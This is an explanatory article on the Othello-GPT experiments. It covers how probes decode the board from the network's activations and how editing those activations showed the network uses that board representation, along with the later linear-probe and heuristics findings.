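# Testing what probes find by editing a model's activations: the Othello-GPT case

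## What is Othello-GPT, and what can a probe show about it?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it like a language model, to predict the next item in a sequence, but they used lists of Othello moves instead of text. They then searched its internal calculations for a representation of the board, which the network had never received as input.

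A dispute about language models motivated the work on Othello-GPT. Some researchers hold that next-word prediction yields only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations without a model of whatever produced the text. Others think that the networks build a world model, which here means an internal representation of the current state of whatever generated the data, even if it can't simulate what happens next. This is hard to test with ordinary text because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a sentence. In Othello, the world is a board of 64 tiles, and a short program can work out its exact state from the moves.

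### The game and the network

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8×8 board, and Black moves first. A player puts a disc on an empty tile, and the move is legal only if it outflanks at least one opposing disc. Opposing discs are outflanked when they form an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All outflanked discs flip to the player's colour, and one move can flip discs in several directions. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player has a legal move, and the player with more discs wins.

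A move can flip a whole run of discs, including ones far from the new disc. If Black holds A1 and White holds the six tiles from B1 to G1, a black disc on H1 turns all six black. White may turn some of them back later. So the player who first took a tile may well not own the disc there twenty moves later, and no one can tell which moves are legal without knowing the discs' current colours.

Li and colleagues gave each playable tile its own token, the unit that a language model reads and predicts. There are 60 tokens because the four centre tiles are occupied when the game starts. The tokens don't encode disc colour or board geometry, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4.

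The network is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 8 layers, 8 attention heads in each layer and vectors of 512 numbers. Each move in the game so far starts out as one such vector. Every layer then computes two updates and adds them to it. Attention brings in information from earlier moves, and a small network called an MLP transforms the result at each position separately. The running vector is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its value after layer ℓ as

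$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position while it processes a particular game. After the eighth layer, a last linear step turns the activation at the latest move into a score for each of the 60 possible next moves.

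This design makes the board awkward to compute. A programmer would write a loop that updates the position after each move. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a transformer has no such loop and must work out the position after every move in parallel, with the same few layers for move 50 as for move 5.

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, and another on 80% of a set of about 140,000 championship games. They then checked, at every step of games held back from training, whether the network's top-ranked move was legal. It was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for a network with untrained weights. This test is lenient because most positions offer several legal moves,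 and the top-ranked move has to match only one of them.

Memorising games cannot explain the network's performance. Every game opens with one of four moves, and Li and colleagues removed all games opening with one of them, C5, from the training data. This cut out a quarter of the game tree. They then trained the network again on 20 million games, and its error rate was 0.02% on sequences that were not in its training data. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some test positions may have come up in training, but the network receives only moves and could not have looked the sequences up. The result does not establish that the network tracks a board, because rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow others would also carry over to new games. Nanda guesses that such rules would be easier to learn than tracking the board, but much less accurate.

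### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to look for the board directly. A probe is a classifier or regressor that learns to predict a chosen property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Here the property was whether a tile was empty, black or white. The researchers paired activations from each layer with the true state of the tiles, trained the probes on 80% of the pairs and counted errors on the rest.

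A linear probe computes

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the activation and $W$ holds one set of 512 weights for each of the three classes. Each class gets a weighted sum as its score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Geometrically, each set of weights is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation points that way. Their nonlinear probe is a two-layer network,

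$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)),$$

in which ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. That small addition lets the probe combine features. It can detect, for instance, that exactly one of two conditions holds, which no single weighted sum can do.

As a baseline, Li and colleagues ran the same probes on a network of the same design with random weights. The table gives the percentage of tiles that each probe got wrong.

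| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, random weights | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
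| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

Always guessing "empty" gives an error of about 47%. Linear probes do better than this even on the random network, but that means little, because whether a tile is occupied follows almost directly from the list of moves. A probe that identified every occupied tile but guessed its colour at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of all tiles. The linear probes all have error rates close to this, and training the network lowers them by only a few points, so on this evidence a linear probe barely recovers colour.

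On the synthetic network, the nonlinear probe's best error is 1.7%, or about one wrong tile per board. The same probe gets about sixteen tiles wrong on a network with random weights. Chance variation cannot explain this gap, because repeated runs with different random seeds differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point or less. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that it does so in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg overturned the second conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), where they found that linear probes succeed when the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

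Other language models trained on Othello also appear to learn the board layout. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them did.

### Why accurate decoding is not enough

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. Saying that the board is decodable is a weak claim in Othello, because the moves completely determine the board. A good enough classifier could therefore work out the board from any activations that preserve the moves. Nanda describes the extreme case of a probe so powerful that it extracts the moves and calculates the position from scratch. Its accuracy would reflect the probe's own computation rather than the model's.

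Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that this worry applies in practice. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Since the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer, the same general form that Li and colleagues later used, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer learned random tags almost as well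 as real ones. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on real tags.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected to control tasks because giving each word a random tag creates a near-trivial task that is nothing like language, and the best model for it purely memorises. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of probing, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. The same uncertainty applies to Othello-GPT, because the state of a tile depends on the whole game.

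For Othello, the random-weights baseline is more informative. If the nonlinear probe could compute the board by itself from whatever trace of the moves survives in the activations, it should have succeeded on the random network too, and it did not. Training must therefore have added something to the activations that makes the board easier to extract. But the baseline cannot show whether the trained network computes the board itself or only simpler features that the probe then combines. The probe would fail on a random network in either case, because that network would have neither.

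Even if a trained network encodes a property, the encoding may be a by-product that the network doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large ordinary sample and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained earlier on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy for this type of network fell to about 61%, still above chance. Othello-GPT's vectors start out random, so it can't have inherited information this way, but it could still encode the board incidentally. For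 example, it might judge whether a move is legal by checking each line of squares separately, and a probe might combine the resulting features into a board that the network never uses as a whole.

Finally, the later layers may not depend on the property at all. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a case in which the activation has two parts. One part contains a perfect world model, and the rest of the network reads only the other. A probe would find the world model, but erasing it would not change the network's output. Control tasks and comparisons with random networks can't detect this problem, because they test only what can be decoded from the activation, not whether it affects the output.

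### Editing as a test, before Othello

To find out, researchers change the activation during a run and watch what the network then does, which is called an intervention. They had been doing this for several years. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. The value of a single unit, later nicknamed the "sentiment neuron", classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed this unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote, it produced mostly favourable or mostly hostile reviews, respectively. The paper showed samples of these reviews but did not score them, and some of the hostile ones contained friendly sentences.

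Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to edit a network's activations. The network had to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences where other nouns came between subject and verb. They trained probes to predict the verb's number, paused the network just after the subject, and adjusted its activations slightly to move the probes' predictions towards the correct number. Accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and predictions for the other words hardly changed. These probes had therefore found something that the network uses. Li and colleagues later edited Othello-GPT on the same principle.

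Removing information can give the opposite verdict. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, worked with BERT, a language model that predicts words in context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it had found, trained another probe on what remained, and went on until no linear probe could beat guessing the commonest label. For a single direction $w$ the deletion is

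$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Deleting information about fine-grained parts of speech cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. Probes could also decode where phrases begin with about 85% accuracy, but deleting that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much a deletion reduced word prediction accuracy, though six is a small sample.

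The phrase result does not prove that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting the same property lowered prediction accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. They also suggested that BERT may use phrase boundaries in layers before the one they edited. And a network can hold the same information in more than one form, as Barez and colleagues note, so deleting one form may leave the output unchanged even if the network uses the information.

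Belinkov's survey compared Giulianelli and colleagues' conclusion that probes can identify features a model uses with Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that they do not always do so. A probe's accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether the model uses a feature. Belinkov suggested that researchers who want to measure this may want to intervene, but he did not argue that every study must. Li and colleagues cited this as the recommendation they were following when they edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

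## How did Li et al. test whether the model uses the board?

Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT the first part of a game, changed its activations partway through its calculation so that the probe found a slightly different board, and let the network finish. If the network relies on the board that the probe finds, its predicted moves should be legal on the altered board, even where they would be illegal in the real game.

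### Editing one disc

The edit begins with the true board B after some sequence of moves. The researchers choose one occupied tile and define a target board B′, which is the same as B except that the disc on that tile has the other colour. They run the network up to a chosen starting layer and take the activation $x$ at the latest move. They then adjust $x$ by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights:

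$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(p_\theta(x),\,B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the nonlinear probe's prediction, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to the tile states on B′. The derivative measures how the loss responds to a small change in each of the 512 numbers in $x$. The update moves $x$ a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the step's length. The edit changes only the activation, not the probe's weights $\theta$ or the network's own weights. Li et al. repeat the step until the probe predicts B′.

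The network then runs its next layer on the edited activation. The researchers edit that layer's output in the same way and repeat the process through the eighth and last layer. The network computes the scores for the next move from the last edited activation.

They edited several layers because the network tends to undo a single edit. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, but at layer 6, before they had edited that layer, the probe's output showed the original disc again. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the original disc stopped coming back. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg attribute the problem to the earlier moves, whose activations still fit the real game because the edit changes only the activation at the latest move. Attention carries information from those earlier activations into the next layer. Editing one layer shifted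 the predictions in the right direction, but less reliably than editing several.

The starting layer matters too. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting at layer 4 and editing five layers. Before layer 4, the activations don't represent the board reliably. If the edits start too late, the probe detects the new board, but the network has too few layers left to compute new moves from it. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained a new Othello network with the same number of layers and also found that the gradient edit worked only if it started before the output of the sixth layer.

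### A worked example

Suppose Black opens at E3 and White replies at D3, flipping the disc on D4. All six discs on the board are now in columns D and E, and it is Black's turn.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | empty | empty | empty |
| **3** | empty | white | black |
| **4** | empty | white | black |
| **5** | empty | white | black |
| **6** | empty | empty | empty |

Black has five legal moves, C2 to C6. C2 is legal because a diagonal from it passes through the white disc on D3 to the black disc on E4. D6 is illegal because the line of three white discs above it ends at an empty tile instead of a black disc.

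Flipping D3 from white to black makes C2 illegal, because a disc there would no longer outflank anything. It also makes D6 legal, because the white discs on D5 and D4 now lie between D6 and a black disc on D3. The other four moves stay legal.

If Othello-GPT computes its moves from the board that the probe finds, D6 should replace C2 among its five top-ranked moves after the edit. If the board information is a by-product that later layers don't use, the probe will find a black disc on D3 but the top five will still be C2 to C6. The edit might also just damage the activation, and the network could then rank highly some moves that are illegal on both boards.

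Kenneth Li, the Othello-GPT paper's first author, explains the idea behind the test with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, a 2023 article in The Gradient. A crow outside a window hears two people playing Othello and starts calling out legal moves, though it can't see the board. The players find birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like their discs. One of them rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The players can conclude that the crow was using the seeds.

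### Scoring the edits

For each test case, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on B′, took that number of top-ranked predictions from the network, and compared the two lists. A predicted move that is illegal on B′ is a false positive, and a legal move missing from the predictions is a false negative. The error is the sum of the two. If $P$ is the set of predicted moves, $L$ the set of legal moves on B′ and $N$ the size of each, then

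$$\text{error} = |P \setminus L| + |L \setminus P| = 2\,(N - |P \cap L|).$$

Each illegal move on the list therefore adds 2 to the error, one for itself and one for the legal move it displaces. In the example, a network unaffected by the edit would have an error of 2, because it would list C2 and leave out D6.

As a baseline, the researchers used a null intervention: they edited nothing but still scored the predictions against B′. They ran 1,000 cases with boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 with boards that it can't.

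| Boards | Average error, no edit | Average error, edit | Misplaced moves in 1,000 cases, no edit | Misplaced moves in 1,000 cases, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 | 1,340 | 60 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 | 1,295 | 30 |

Flipping one disc changes whether a move is legal on only 2.12 tiles on average, so a network unaffected by the edit would still get most of the legal moves right. This is why the errors need to be compared with the baseline. By that measure, the edit removed about 96% of the errors on reachable boards and 98% on unreachable ones.

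The score does not measure how the network spreads its probability over the moves it lists, so Li and colleagues also measured how far the whole distribution was from an even spread over the legal moves. The results followed a similar trend.

These figures are for the starting layer that did best on the same cases. Li and colleagues report that the choice of optimiser, step size and number of steps made little difference. They also tried penalising changes to the probe's predictions elsewhere on the board, because one activation encodes all 64 tiles and an edit to one disc can disturb others. With the edit starting at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, with no clear trend as the penalty grew. Even 0.77 is far below the baseline, but the success rate evidently depends on how the researchers set up the edit.

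The benchmark also tested only changes of colour, never a change from occupied to empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* tested that change by erasing discs that players had already placed. The gradient edit had an average error of 0.11 on this task, compared with 2.73 for no edit.

### Boards that no game can reach

The unreachable boards are a harder test because they rule out another explanation. If a real game leads to B′, the edited activation might resemble the one the network computes for that game. The network could then pick the right moves from what it has learned about similar move sequences, without using a board. No sequence of moves leads to an unreachable board, so the network can't have learned from training which moves usually follow it. Kenneth Li's article gives the example of a board with two disconnected blocks of discs,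 which is impossible because every new disc has to touch one already there.

The test is strong evidence that the model isn't recalling whole games, but it doesn't rule out that the model checks each line of squares separately. A board that is impossible in a real game can still contain lines that are each common in real games.

It is also unclear how cleanly the two sets divide. Brodjian and colleagues based their flips on Li and colleagues' code and point out that this code doesn't guarantee a reachable board. Even the worked example above produces an impossible one. After Black's first move, the board always has four black discs and one white disc, and White's reply flips at least one black disc. Black can therefore have at most three of the six discs after two moves, but has four once D3 is flipped.

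Brodjian and colleagues, working with their own network, checked whether each edited board was reachable by searching exhaustively for games that end on it. Of 1,000 boards made by flipping one disc after 20 moves, 441 were reachable and 555 were not, and the search was inconclusive for the other four. They scored the edits on a scale from −1, where the network's predictions fit the original board, to +1, where the predictions fit the edited one. The gradient edit scored +0.84 on reachable boards and +0.82 on unreachable ones. So even if some of the boards Li and colleagues called reachable were actually unreachable, this probably made little difference to their result.

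### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used the edit to find which discs a given prediction depends on. They flipped each disc in turn inside the network and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. They then coloured the board by these values and called the result a latent saliency map, "latent" because the edits change the network's internal activations, not its input.

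The maps for the network trained on random games mostly highlight the discs that make the move legal. The maps for the network trained on championship games also highlight many other discs, which makes sense if it has learned from players who choose moves strategically.

The maps can miss discs when a move is legal for more than one reason. In the worked example, a black disc on C3 would outflank D3 along the row and D4 along a diagonal. Flipping D3 leaves the move legal because it would still outflank D4, so D3 should get a low value on the map for C3, even though playing C3 would capture it.

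### Could the edit itself have misled the researchers?

Nanda was wary of the method because gradient descent is a powerful search procedure that can easily push a network into a state far from its normal functioning. The search stops when the probe's prediction changes, and there may be many ways to change that prediction without changing whatever the later layers use. Image classifiers have a similar weakness to adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny, carefully chosen changes that make a classifier mislabel them, though they look the same to a person.

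*What if This Modified That?* (2021) had already used gradient descent through probes to edit language models and noted the resemblance to adversarial attacks. It tested whether an edit changed the model's output as well as the probe's.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, ran into this problem with a small transformer they had trained on two arithmetic tasks. Their nonlinear probes could decode a quantity that was irrelevant to the task. When they used these probes to edit activations, the network's answers did not change to match the edits, even for quantities that another causal method showed the network was using. They concluded that the edits had acted mainly as adversarial examples for the probe.

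Nanda had doubts about the technique but considered the result very strong evidence, because the network's predictions changed to fit the new board, and working out the legal moves on a board is not a trivial computation. If the edit had changed only the probe's output, the predictions should have stayed the same, and if it had wrecked the activation, the network should have predicted many illegal moves. Gradient descent could not have optimized for the right moves directly either. The update formula contains the target board but no list of legal moves, which the researchers used only for scoring, so the network itself had to work out the moves from the altered board.

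### How strong a claim the result supports

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed definitions that help show how much the experiment establishes. They split a network in two at some layer. The first part computes an activation $z$, and the second part, $f_2$, turns $z$ into the output. A function $g$ reads the world model from $z$. In Othello-GPT, $g$ is the probe and $g(z)$ is the board.

A world model is *causally complete* if there is a function $\varphi_2$ such that

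$$f_2(z) = \varphi_2(g(z)).$$

This means that the board alone determines the entire output, and nothing else in the activation makes any difference. A world model is *causal* under the weaker condition

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z)),$$

where $h$ picks out one aspect of the output, which must vary from input to input. The sentiment neuron is their example of a world model that is causal but incomplete, because it affects the tone of a review but usually doesn't determine the next character. In practice these equations need to hold only approximately, since few networks do anything perfectly.

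For Othello-GPT, $h$ can be the list of top-ranked moves and $\varphi_2$ the rules of the game. When Li and colleagues changed the board, the list changed almost exactly as the rules require, so the board counts as a causal world model. The definition assumes a cut at a single layer, but the experiment edited one position at several layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat this as a series of cuts with an edit at each. They also think someone may find a way to edit all positions at a single layer, which would match the definition more closely.

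The experiment does not show that the board is causally complete. Causal completeness would require any two activations with the same board to give the same 60 scores, and the benchmark checked only which moves scored highest. A board in black and white doesn't always determine even the legal moves, because players sometimes pass, and you can then no longer work out whose turn it is from the number of discs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite evidence that Othello-GPT also relies on brittle rules of thumb, and they acknowledge that a world model may explain only part of what a network does.

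## Why did linear probes fail at first, and what did the corrected probe reveal?

Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because the researchers trained them to predict whether each disc was black or white, whereas Othello-GPT represents whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe trained with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" classifies more than 99% of tiles correctly.

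### Why a linear probe can't find colour

Let $s = +1$ when Black is about to move and $s = -1$ when White is. For an occupied tile, let $m = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $m = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let the disc's colour be $c = +1$ for black and $c = -1$ for white. Then $c = s \cdot m$.

| About to move | Disc belongs to | $s$ | $m$ | Colour $c = s \cdot m$ |
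|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | theirs | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | theirs | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores $s$ and $m$ along two separate directions. Any weighted sum of the activation's coordinates then depends on them only through

$$f(s,m) = as + bm + d,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are constants. To recover colour, $f$ has to be positive in the two black rows and negative in the two white rows. But the black rows add up to $f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = 2d$, and the white rows add up to $f(1,-1) + f(-1,1) = 2d$ as well. The same number would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works.

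A nonlinear probe has no such trouble. Two hidden units are enough, because for these four cases

$$s \cdot m = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+m) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-m) - 1.$$

Nanda conjectured that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned to extract whose turn it was and whose disc it was, then combine the two. He had indirect evidence. When he trained a linear probe only on positions with Black to move, where $s$ never changes, it was nearly perfect. It also worked fairly well with White to move once he swapped its black and white outputs, though less well in the corners.

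### How Nanda found the right labels

Nanda started from individual neurons rather than from this algebra. He was looking for ones with an understandable role and noticed that some were active on every other move. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, and the same pattern with the colours swapped when White was about to move.

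Both patterns are the same in terms of players, because in each one D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. Nanda later found that the neuron also seems to depend on C0 being empty. He counts rows and layers from 0, so C0, D1 and E2 are adjacent on a diagonal. The full pattern makes a move on C0 legal. He got his main results in about 20 hours, over a weekend.

Researchers disagreed beforehand about the outcome. By Nanda's account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello-GPT paper, thought the representation was nonlinear.

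A linear readout helps researchers work out how a network computes something. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so a linear readout of it splits into one contribution from each. Researchers can then trace which attention head or neuron pushed a tile towards "theirs". A nonlinear readout doesn't split up this way.

### What the corrected probe found

Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg tested the idea properly in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, using Li and colleagues' synthetic network. At its best layer, the linear probe for mine, theirs and empty was right on 99.6% of tiles. With the labels black, white and empty, the best linear probe reached 75.0% and the best nonlinear probe 98.7%. Given suitable labels, the linear probe slightly outperformed the nonlinear one, and because it is simpler, there is much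 less reason to suspect that the probe itself computes the board.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got almost the same peaks, 99.5% and 75.8%. They also found that many attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move or only to the opponent's moves, including nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers. This suggests that the new labels match how the network itself organises the game, rather than just helping the probe.

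Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the linear probe with a simple predictor that is given which player placed each disc but ignores flips. With black and white labels, the predictor gets 80% of tiles right and the probe 74%. With mine and theirs labels, the predictor gets 81% and the probe 99%. Garg calculates that the probe closes 92% of the gap between the predictor's score and a perfect one. A linear probe therefore shows that the network has kept track of flips only with the corrected labels.

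### Editing by adding a vector

A linear probe also makes editing much simpler. To change tile $t$ to state $d$ (mine, theirs or empty), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg add the probe's direction for that state to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{t,d},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They do this at every layer, with a single addition each time instead of a series of gradient steps. They used 1,000 test cases and the same error score as Li and colleagues.

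| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flips, the two methods are about equally good. A difference of 0.02 amounts to 20 errors in 1,000 cases.

Nanda's original blog post gave much weaker evidence that this kind of edit works. He showed a handful of examples and called them the weakest part of his investigation. He reversed the activation's coordinate along the mine/theirs direction, usually after layer 4, but had to adjust the strength from case to case. One example worked well only when he edited layer 3 instead. Flipping two discs at once had a weaker and more fragile effect, and newly legal moves tended to score lower than moves that had been legal all along. The benchmark of 1,000 cases addressed the concern that the first examples might have been lucky.

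As with the gradient edit, the predictions changed reliably only when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg edited several layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the network may partly undo the edit.

Hazineh and colleagues instead edited one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, let the network process B, and edited the activation so that the probe decoded the board that A would have produced. If the network uses the board at that layer, its move scores should then resemble those it gives after A. Averaged over 50 games, this worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no visible effect on the choice of move, even though the probe was close to its highest accuracy there.

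The same team found that a network with only one layer also has a linearly decodable board, but editing it didn't change the moves as expected. This isn't clear evidence that the network doesn't use the board, because only the final linear step that produces the scores comes after that layer, and that step can't work out legal moves from an edited board. A four-layer network with one attention head per layer responded to edits much like the full-sized one.

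### What the first edits could and couldn't settle

Li and colleagues were right that Othello-GPT uses the board, but their edits didn't establish how the network encodes it. These two questions are easy to confuse. Nanda, for example, had taken the success of those edits as moderate evidence for a nonlinear representation.

If his conjecture about the product is right, it would explain why the gradient edit worked even though it went through a probe with the wrong labels. When $c = s \cdot m$, the derivative of $c$ with respect to $m$ is $s$. To turn a disc black, gradient descent therefore pushes the activation towards "mine" on Black's turn and towards "theirs" on White's, which is the correct edit in both cases. It could also change the colour by changing $s$, but that would flip every other disc, and the target board leaves those unchanged.

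The linear description may also need revising. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) point out that the linear probe treats the board as 192 separate directions, three for each tile. They trained a probe that instead combines a vector for the tile with a vector for its state. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Edits through either probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several tiles at once, so we again can't use the edits to decide which description is better. Lee and colleagues largely recovered the linear directions from their new probe, and they suggest that such directions may be projections of a more structured representation.

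### Legal moves sometimes appear before the board

If the network always computed the board first and the legal moves second, the full board should be decodable at an earlier layer than the moves. To check this, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found the first layer at which the probe got all 64 tiles right for each position. They then applied the network's final scoring step to every layer and found the first at which the top-ranked moves were all legal.

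From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came before the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Getting all 64 tiles right is a demanding standard, so the researchers also tried requiring only 90% of the board, or only the tiles needed to make each legal move playable. They still found legal moves coming before the board late in the game.

One possible reason is that the task gets easier. Near the end of the game, few tiles are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so the network might do well by checking whether an empty tile has the right neighbours. But the network still uses its representation of the board at this stage. When the researchers edited that representation in 1,000 positions after move 30, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.99 without an edit. They suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves, or that it makes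 a rough guess in early layers and refines it later using the board.

Hazineh and colleagues, by contrast, found that their edits had little effect late in the game, and suspected that the network might rely only on surface statistics at that stage. But they edited only one layer, so the strong effect of editing every layer is better evidence on whether the network still uses its representation of the board.

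Othello-GPT is worse at predicting legal moves late in the game than at the start. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability it gives to illegal moves, which rose over the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01% is much lower because it counts only the top-ranked move.

### A bag of heuristics?

In 2024, a group in Nanda's research training programme looked for the algorithm Othello-GPT uses to compute the board and concluded that there probably wasn't a compact one. Their best guess was that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that each cover a small part of the board and aren't always right. They couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single, more general algorithm.

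The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows neuron 421 in layer 1 (L1N421). The neuron implements roughly this rule: if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right because D4, a central tile, always has a disc on it. If that disc belongs to the player who took A4, and the opponent holds B4 and C4, those two discs flip. The turn then passes, so all four discs are "theirs" for the player about to move.

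A neuron in the previous layer, L0N377, helps by suppressing L1N421 when B4 is empty. Once someone has played on B4, attention heads suppress L0N377, so L1N421 can fire.

The rule doesn't check who owns the discs, so it can go wrong. Suppose the player who took A4 already held B4, and the opponent held C4. Nothing flips along this line, and C4 is "mine" for the player about to move, but the neuron still pushes it towards "theirs". In such cases the network doesn't get the tiles right until later layers. The neuron also applies its rule only at this spot on the board, whereas a general procedure for flipping discs would work everywhere.

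The group found similar specialisation in how the network picks moves. They identified 610 neurons that almost perfectly detect sets of board patterns, each of which makes one particular move legal. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, the neurons instead held the move's probability down.

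In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) followed this up with an automated search. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

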